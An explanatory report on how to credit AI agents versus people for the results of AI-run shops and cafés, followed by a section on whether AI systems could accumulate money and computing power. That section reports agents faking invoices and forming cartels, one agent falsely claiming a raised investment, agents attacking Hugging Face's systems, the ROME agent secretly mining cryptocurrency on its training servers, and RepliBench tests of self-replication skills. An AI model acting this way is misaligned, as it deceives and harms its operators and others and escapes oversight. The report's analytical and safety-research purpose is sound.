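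The results of such tests can't simply be added together. Suppose a shop makes $1,000 a month and needs both an agent to order the goods and a person to carry them. If either is missing, the shop makes nothing, so each seems responsible for the whole $1,000. Now suppose the shop also has a compulsory price check and a human reviewer that catch the same bad deals. Removing one of these safeguards changes nothing, so each seems worthless, but removing both could ruin the shop.

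The result also depends on what the remaining people are allowed to do. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how two customers tried to buy two mugs from Andon Market in June while Luna was offline. The clerk had no authority to take any form of payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The outage was an accidental test of the shop without its AI, and it suggests that the shop can't sell anything without Luna. That dependence comes from how Andon Labs set up the shop, since a clerk with an ordinary till could have sold the mugs on the spot.

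A better test replaces the agent with something else that can do the job. The simplest replacement is a fixed rule, such as ordering 30 more cans whenever fewer than ten remain and charging 50% more than they cost. This rule would have avoided the tungsten losses in Anthropic's first office shop because it never sells below cost. But it could not have taken special orders, which the founders said drove most of the interest in the shop. A fair comparison would therefore need to pair the rule with a web form for special orders, or limit both the rule and the agent to snacks.

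Replacing the agent with a human manager would show whether an owner should hire the agent, which is a different question from how much of the result was the agent's. The comparison would favour the agent unless the manager had the same help, including paid restocking, free answers from Andon Labs and a colleague who checks every purchase.

In Lichtenberg's article, Lukas Petersson advised companies to have an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This makes it easy to compare individual decisions, because the manager and the AI can each write down what they would order every morning. But only the manager's decisions take effect. If the AI would have charged $3 for a drink that the manager sells for $2.50, no customer sees the higher price, and nobody learns which price makes more money.

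### Shops with and without an agent

To compare profits, researchers need a group of similar shops and should choose at random which ones get the agent. No one has done this. Andon Labs calls its café a "controlled experiment", according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, and Blooloop quotes the company using the same words for the San Francisco shop. The phrase usually implies a comparison group, but neither business is paired with a similar one run by a person. Here it seems to mean that the company supervises the business and guarantees the staff's pay.

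The founders told Latent Space that their two sites, a café and a shop, can't show with any statistical confidence which models make a profit. When a host suggested having different models run the same shop, they said they were planning to try it.

Suppose, for example, that the monthly profits of similar small shops have a standard deviation of $400. If an AI agent adds $400 a month to a shop's profit, researchers would need roughly 16 shops with the agent and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it adds only $100, they would need roughly 250 of each.

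Switching the agent on and off in the same shop takes fewer sites, because the location and the regular customers stay the same. If a shop's monthly profit has a standard deviation of $150, about 35 pairs of months would be enough to detect a gain of $100. Seven machines, as many as Andon Labs had in 2025, could provide these in ten months. The weakness of this design is that one month affects the next, since customers who got a free tungsten cube from the agent in March may expect one from the human manager in April.

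### Accounts that charge for everything

Full accounts would include the market price of everything the business uses, even help that people give for free. For Andon Market, it is unclear who pays the rent. Axios reported in April that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years, though it also wrongly described Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic. But Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods covers the rent and operating costs. If Andon Labs paid the rent separately, the project had used about $76,000 by August, almost twice the fall in Luna's balance.

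More is known about the shop's sales than about its costs. The SFGate reporter saw screens in the shop that show sales to the dollar, and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The shop would therefore lose money even if the building, staff and goods were free.

Publicity is the hardest item to price. One method is to estimate what it would have cost to attract the same number of visitors by advertising. If advertising costs $2 a visitor, a newspaper story that brings in 1,000 people is worth $2,000. This overstates the story's value if people who come to look at an AI buy less than other customers. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

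The price of donated labour is also debatable. The employee who told Cash that its onion contract was illegal may have spent a minute on the message, which is worth about 33 cents at a shelf stacker's $20 an hour. A lawyer would have charged far more for the same advice. Accounts like these can show whether a business covers its costs, but not who caused the result, because a poor manager in a busy station may make more money than a brilliant one in a bad location.

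### What changed in Project Vend's second phase

Phase two of Project Vend shows why attribution is hard even when the company cooperates and keeps plenty of records. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and roles while its employees were losing interest in discounts. The shop also expanded, and Anthropic's published profit chart combines all locations, so customers at a new office could have raised the total even if the agent had not improved. People also did more work, as two new helpers stocked the fridges in their own offices.

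Comparing the shop before and after shows the combined effect of all these changes. Separating the effects of just five (model, tools, instructions, roles and customers) by testing every combination would take 2⁵, or 32, trials. At four weeks each, they would take one shop almost two and a half years, and the models would be obsolete long before the end. Eight well-chosen combinations would be enough if each change had the same effect regardless of the others, but that is unlikely. For example, an instruction to research prices does little for an agent without a good search tool.

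Anthropic also lent a machine to The Wall Street Journal, where it served new customers and lost money. The losses suggest that the office shop's profits depended partly on employees who had stopped trying to cheat it. But journalists looking for a good story probably tried harder to cheat it than ordinary customers would.

Anthropic could still test some of the changes with little effort. It has the customers' old Slack requests and could give the same 200 to the old and new models, with and without the new tools and instructions. Comparing each quote with the item's actual cost would show which change did most to stop the agent from selling at a loss. The customers' mood would not affect the comparison, because every version would receive identical messages. The test would not cover the haggling after a quote, since a customer who hears a different price will write a different reply.

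For now, the best guide is Anthropic's own judgement that the compulsory price checks helped a great deal and Cash helped little. Credit for the checks can be divided in more than one way, since people wrote the procedure once and the agent then followed it for every request. A person who approves every purchase, by contrast, has to keep working for as long as the shop is open. That continuing help matters more to whether the agent could run a shop unaided, because an agent can keep using a good procedure after the person who wrote it has left.

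### Dividing $1,000 between people and an agent

Suppose researchers did manage to run a shop in every combination, and found that people alone earned $600 a month, the agent alone lost $200, and together they earned $1,000. The agent's contribution would seem to be a gain of $400 if it joined after the people, but a loss of $200 if it joined first.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could join. With two contributors there are two orders:

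| Order of joining | Added by the people | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| People, then agent | $600 | $400 |
| Agent, then people | $1,200 | −$200 |
| Average | $900 | $100 |

The two averages always add up to the actual profit, here $1,000, which solves the double counting that ablations can produce.

An owner may care more about what else could do the agent's job. If the people and a simple reordering rule would earn $900, the agent's gain over the rule is also $100. That the two figures match is a coincidence, as changing one number at a time shows:

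| Invented case | People alone | Agent alone | People and agent | People and rule | Agent's Shapley value | Agent's gain over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $600 | −$200 | $1,000 | $900 | $100 | $100 |
| Better rule | $600 | −$200 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $100 | −$50 |
| Agent reckless when alone | $600 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $900 | −$300 | $100 |
| People weaker when alone | $200 | −$200 | $1,000 | $900 | $300 | $100 |

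With the better rule, the owner should drop the agent, although its Shapley value is unchanged. The reckless agent has a negative Shapley value because it would lose so much unsupervised, but an owner who will supervise it anyway still earns $100 more with it than with the rule. The gain over a rule is therefore the better guide for an owner deciding whether to use the agent. The Shapley value is a way of sharing credit that takes into account how the agent would do by itself.

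The Shapley value's main weakness in practice is that it requires an estimate of what every combination of contributors would earn, including the agent alone. An agent alone in a real shop sells nothing, because nobody is there to handle the stock, and researchers would have to decide whether "alone" includes paid labour, a lease or a bank account. The answer also depends on how they group the people. Suppose a shop needs an agent, a worker and a landlord, and makes $900 only when it has all three. Each has a Shapley value of $300. If the researchers treat the worker and landlord as one contributor, the agent's share rises to $450. Listing everyone separately avoids this but soon becomes impractical, since six contributors can form 64 combinations.

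### Whether help cancels credit

People who defend the agents' achievements point out that human managers rely on others too. A shopkeeper rents the building, borrows money and pays someone to paint the walls. According to Blooloop, Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished, and it found a contractor to build the furniture. If a human manager had done this, few people would credit the painters with opening the shop. In Lichtenberg's article, Petersson similarly says that Andon Labs' businesses have no human decision-makers, although people still do the physical work.

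Sceptics reply that no ordinary business gets help on these terms. Andon Labs told The Next Web that it had never expected the shop to make a profit, and few landlords or lenders would be so patient. Its staff review the agent's important decisions because studying them is the company's work. A normal shop also can't count on publicity from national newspapers, which reported this one's staffing problems. The clerk at Andon Market said, in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, that he almost felt he ran the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist.

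Both sides exaggerate. The Next Web credits Luna with the shop's brand, stock, prices and hiring, but also writes that every one of its important decisions has followed a human prompt. That is true of these choices only in the sense that Andon Labs had told Luna to open a shop, and employees act on such instructions all the time. But a business in which people approve large purchases and carry out dismissals does have human decision-makers. The clerk's account is mixed too, since he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff need time off.

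The disagreement is easier to settle by considering each kind of help separately. If the business pays the market rate for help out of its own takings, the help is an ordinary cost, whether the manager is a person or an AI. The café baristas' wages would be an ordinary cost if the café earned enough to pay them. If a sponsor provides the help free, or pays for it from a budget that the business never replenishes, it is a subsidy. Human founders also get subsidies, from parents or investors, but they usually have to persuade someone to provide the money, whereas Luna and Mona started with theirs.

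Help that corrects the agent's judgement is not evidence of the agent's own ability, even if the business pays for it. A barista who knows that eggs explode in a high-speed oven is useful to the café, but this doesn't show that Mona has good judgement. On this basis, Luna deserves credit for finding the painters but little for the dismissal. None of the real businesses' overall profits or losses can be attributed to the agent alone. If Andon Labs chose a poor street for the café, for example, Mona is not responsible for that part of the loss.

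### What future trials should disclose

Operators do not have to disclose how much people helped, and this will matter more as such trials multiply. In September 2026, according to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. It opened as a research preview with a waiting list, and the company said it wanted to make many more real-world experiments possible.

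A minimum disclosure could fit on a few pages:

1. **Set-up.** The models, tools and full instructions, with the date of every change.
2. **All attempts.** How many agents or businesses the operator started, including any that it stopped or abandoned.
3. **Human acts.** A log that software keeps, with the type of each act, what the agent had proposed, what happened instead and how much money was at stake.
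4. **Full accounts.** Revenue, goods, rent, wages and inference, with unpaid hours listed separately and a note of who paid each bill.
5. **Customers.** How they heard of the business, and how many work for the operator or its partners.
6. **Control.** Who owns the accounts, who can stop the agent, and which payments need approval.
7. **Comparison.** A simple rule or a human manager with the same budget and help, which the operator chooses before the trial begins.

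Most of this takes little work. Truth Terminal's operator could have saved the rejected drafts, and a shop can ask customers at the checkout how they heard of it. The comparison is the hardest item because it requires running a second business or giving up half the trial's months. An operator who can't do either could still publish the other six items and avoid claiming that the agent did better than a person would have.

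Some records would need editing before publication. A log of how Luna supervised its staff contains private information about a worker who lost their job, and customers' messages may be confidential. An operator could publish the type and cost of each act and let an independent auditor read the rest. A certificate like TEE_HEE's could confirm that nobody else had used the agent's accounts, but it would not show whether people had given the agent advice or labour.

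A platform such as Pion could collect much of the log automatically, because the agents' email, phone calls, banking and web browsing all pass through it. It would miss help given outside the platform, such as a friend of the owner telling twenty colleagues to buy something, or a clerk fixing the problems caused by a bad order. Operators would have to report that help themselves, and those who want their agent to look independent have a reason to leave it out.

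## What the failures say about AI systems accumulating resources

In all of these trials, people opened the agent's accounts or paid for its computing before it made any decisions. An agent that loses money with that much help is a poor manager, but this doesn't settle whether an AI system could gather money and computing power without human support. An agent that runs a shop well might still be unable to open a bank account, and one too careless to run a café might profit from using other people's computers.

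Researchers were studying this second ability before anyone gave an agent a shop to run. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call it "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent acquires resources, copies itself and adapts to new challenges.

### What an agent would need

To accumulate resources alone, an agent would need:

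1. accounts, and an identity that banks and websites accept;
2. some first capital, or a way to earn without any;
3. income above its running costs;
4. something worth buying with the surplus;
5. enough control of the proceeds that nobody can simply take them back.

Several agents got stuck almost immediately because they couldn't open the accounts they needed. In *I'm an AI agent trying to earn $100 in Bitcoin*, Colony-0 describes starting with no money, bank account or identity. It tried more than 20 platforms, got into five, and earned about three cents in 72 hours. *Day 3* (2026), a blog about a similar attempt, concludes that most ways of earning online depend more on having an identity than on doing work. Freelance sites require a human profile, and payment companies require a human's bank account. These trials are small and self-reported, but bot detectors also kept GPT-5.6 Sol off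 Reddit and Product Hunt when it ran the toilet diary app.

People can remove this obstacle in an afternoon. Bottleneck Labs did so for its next seven agents, which still had no paying customers.

Sponsors supplied the capital in nearly every trial, and Truth Terminal received its capital as gifts. The trials tested reinvestment very little, because most gave the agent one shop or one machine. In the first Vending-Bench, starting with $2,500 instead of $500 barely raised sales, since the machine's 12 slots limited how much stock it could use. An agent could instead spend its surplus on running more copies of itself, but this helps only if each copy earns more than it costs.

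### The break-even condition

At a minimum, an agent without a sponsor must satisfy

daily gross profit > daily inference cost + daily hosting cost

Advertising, wages and fees add to what the agent must earn to break even. If it earns less, its savings divided by the daily shortfall give the number of days until it runs out of money.

The seven agents in the 72-hour trial used about $2,800 of inference, or $400 each, and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs paid for the inference separately. If the agents had paid for it from their $300 balances, the average one would have run out of money after 54 hours, even without buying anything else.

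Cheaper models would cut the bill considerably. The agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million. Build Fast with AI lists two leading models at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written in September 2026. At those prices the bill would be about $3,100, close to what the trial cost. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, listed at $1.25 and $4.25, it would be about $373. The table compares these costs with sales at $49, the lowest price on the Qwen agent's invoices, and includes no other costs of delivering the work.

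| Case | Inference per agent per day | How long $300 lasts without income | $49 sales needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol running the diary app | About $348 | 21 hours | 7.1 |
| Average agent in the 72-hour trial | $133 | 54 hours | 2.7 |
| The same tokens at Muse Spark 1.3's price | $18 | 17 days | 0.4 |

A server at $10 a day, as in the trial in Poland, would raise the last case to $28 a day. A cheaper model may also need more tokens to do the same work, or do it worse.

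A longer trial helps only if income grows. With no sales, an agent that costs $133 a day to run loses about $4,000 a month. If its gross profit were instead $2 on the first day and rose by $2 every day, as reviews and returning customers built up, it would run at a loss for 66 days and need about $4,400 in savings to cover the losses. If it cost $18 a day to run, the same agent would break even on day nine, after using about $70 of its savings. Cheaper inference therefore lowers the income an agent needs and gives it longer to reach that income.

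Cheaper inference can't make a business profitable if it loses money before inference costs. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench lost an average of $57 a day each excluding those costs, so they would have failed even if the models had been free to run.

In simulation, the condition is already easy to meet. GPT-6 Astra gained an average of about $15,000 in a simulated year on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, or $41 a day. Inference costs $810 a run, or about $2.20 per simulated day. Paying a person $20 a day to fill the machine would still leave a surplus of about $19. But simulated customers come to the machine on their own, and the agent needs only 8 to 16 messages a day to manage it. The agents that had to search for customers used about 60 times as much inference per day.

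### Who owns what an agent earns

An agent can also do paid work without getting money it can use. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an operator who signed his agent up to job boards for AI agents. On the first board, it completed 192 tasks and won all 192 awards, but by morning it had no spendable money. The boards that do pay send the money to a bank account that the agent's owner controls.

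Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a website written in the voice of an AI operator called Tally, says a human set up the accounts because there are "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own a bank balance or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Only the person or company that holds the account can do either, and they can also empty the account.

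An agent may be able to spend money it doesn't legally own. A program that holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, as TEE_HEE did, can make payments without going through a bank. It would still need sellers who accept the currency, and it would have no legal claim if somebody stole the key.

A company or foundation could also own the money and let an agent direct it. Truth Terminal's council decides how to use the bot's wallet, but another council might do whatever its agent recommended. When owners trust an agent too much, their legal ownership does little to limit it, though legal ownership is still a strong barrier to an AI system with no human allies.

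### Five causes of failure

The agents' failures have at least five causes, and newer models and tools have not reduced them equally.

| Cause | Early example | Later evidence | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagerness to please | Tungsten cubes sold below cost | More realistic quotes in Anthropic's shop | Shrank, with lapses |
| Lost memory | Vending agents that stopped selling | Full simulated years, but repeat orders at the café | Shrank mainly in simulation |
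| Weak initiative | $100 offer for Irn-Bru ignored | Long pauses and businesses that barely advertised | No steady change |
| Lack of trust and customers | No new revenue from the diary app | 12 sales across 15 businesses | Shrank slightly, if at all |
| Misconduct | Invented colleagues and tools | Cartels and fake invoices | Varied by model |

In August 2025 Andon Labs called its eager-to-please office agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. By 2026 Claudius was less likely to quote too low a price, partly because of better models and partly because of a compulsory price check. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, still let a worker buy snacks with the company card before reversing its decision. Eagerness to please matters more in an agent working alone, because no colleague could stop it from giving its savings to a persuasive stranger.

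Agents' memory has improved most clearly in simulation. In the first Vending-Bench, the best model had three successful runs and two failures. GPT-6 Astra's average in the second version has a margin of about ±7%, so few of its runs are likely to have collapsed halfway. In real businesses, Mona forgot orders and Luna lost its staff handbook.

Remembering more can also preserve mistakes. R&D World reports that Kyle, the agent that helped run Evan Ratliff's start-up, falsely claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. An agent that relied on a memory like this when managing its own money could spend money it didn't have.

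How much initiative agents show depends on the model and the setting. The agents' long pauses in the 72-hour trial reduced Bottleneck Labs' inference bill but not the agents' own expenses, so they probably weren't pausing to save money, unless they misunderstood who was paying. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being asked. Perhaps agents show more initiative when they can pursue an opportunity by sending a few emails than when they have to invent a product and find a market for it.

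Build Fast with AI argues that of all the constraints on these agents, better models will help least with a lack of trust, because an unsolicited email from a stranger rarely leads to a sale, whoever wrote it. The Qwen agent persuaded one developer to recommend its software audits on X in exchange for a free audit, but this brought in no revenue. Three months later, Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales. This is a sign of progress, but the better result may be due to the budget and the rules rather than the model, because Fable had more than three times as much money per business and could reach people already searching on Google.

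Misconduct has not declined steadily either. Andon Labs saw less of it in Claude Opus 4.8 than in earlier Claude models, then more in Fable 5. Misconduct could become more harmful as agents get better at business, because an agent that no longer gives in to customers may press them too hard.

### Taking resources without permission

An agent that steals resources can avoid many of these problems, since it doesn't need customers. It can also profit from work that would otherwise lose money, because the victim pays the costs. Suppose mining cryptocurrency on a rented processor costs $2 an hour and produces 20 cents' worth of coins. Someone paying the rent would lose $1.80 an hour, but an intruder using someone else's processor would gain 20 cents an hour.

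The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests related abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

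The best models did well at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. A real attempt would require completing several such steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Those models are now more than a year old, so the judgement may not apply to the best current ones.

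In a more recent case, agents that were being evaluated reached other people's systems outside the test. Build Fast with AI reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not trying to earn money, but they gained access to computers without permission, and that access is also a resource.

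The clearest report of an agent diverting resources to make money comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper by the team behind ROME, an agent built with Alibaba's computing infrastructure. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers training ROME, and the team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. When the alerts kept returning, the researchers compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that they matched episodes when the agent was using tools and running code.

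The agent used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one. The researchers then wrote training examples in which an agent encounters and avoids a hidden security risk. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that they also tightened the model's restrictions.

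The paper calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of training an agent by trial and error. That would be consistent with the old argument that resources are useful for almost any goal, but the coins didn't help with the agent's tasks, and the team ran no experiment to find out why it mined them. The model may instead have reproduced a pattern from its training text, which probably contains many accounts of hijacked servers mining coins. The paper also doesn't report how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins. Its account is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to become rich.

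Business losses may also push agents towards illegal options. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and the tools available for recovering them were often harmful. Because the researchers supplied these options, the experiment tests whether agents will choose an illegal one, not whether they could find one themselves or profit from it in the real world.

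### Three ways to read the record

One reading is that human institutions are a barrier to AI systems accumulating resources. Banks check identities, websites block bots, email providers limit messages, and customers ignore strangers. These defences stopped or slowed agents whose technical work was good. Most were designed to stop spam and fraud, but they also limit AI systems doing honest business.

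The weakness of this reading is that institutions can give agents access whenever doing so is profitable. Bottleneck Labs bought most of what its agents needed from existing companies, and Andon Labs' platform supplies each business with a US bank account and a debit card. As more companies sell such services, the barrier may come to depend on how carefully those companies check who operates each agent and what the agent is doing.

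The failures may instead reflect temporary gaps in models and tools. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded from Make Me a Million-Bench that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Scores in simulated markets have tripled in less than a year, and at a cheaper model's price, an agent's daily costs could fall below the price of a single audit.

Competition could keep profits low even after those gaps close. If one agent can earn $50 a day by writing energy reports, thousands of others can enter the same market, and prices will fall towards the cost of running the agents. Tally, which sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, found another AI selling similar kits. After about 200 days, that AI's website still reported no revenue. Better models should help an agent most while its competitors don't have them.

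A third reading is that observers should watch for theft, fraud and willing human partners rather than lawful trade, because they matter more. The largest fortune in these cases came from gifts to Truth Terminal, and people handled all the money. A human partner can supply an identity, a bank account and capital at once, and may do so out of curiosity, greed or affection. Anthropic likewise treats people misusing money-making agents as the more immediate worry, and AIs acquiring resources without human oversight as a longer-term one.

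Illegal income is harder to keep, though. A firewall exposed ROME's mining, and complaints from recipients ended the Qwen agent's invoicing. In AISI's tests, keeping access to computers was among the hardest steps. But an agent that had successfully hidden its income would be missing from the record.

A trial could help separate the first two readings. Researchers would charge each agent for its own inference and hosting, and end its run when its balance reached zero. Half the agents would receive verified accounts, and the other half would have to obtain accounts lawfully. If only the agents given accounts survived, identity checks would be the main barrier. If both groups ran out of money, the researchers could repeat the trial with newer models to see whether they lasted longer. Nobody could responsibly test theft this way in an open market, so evidence about it will have to come from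 sealed simulations and incidents like ROME's.
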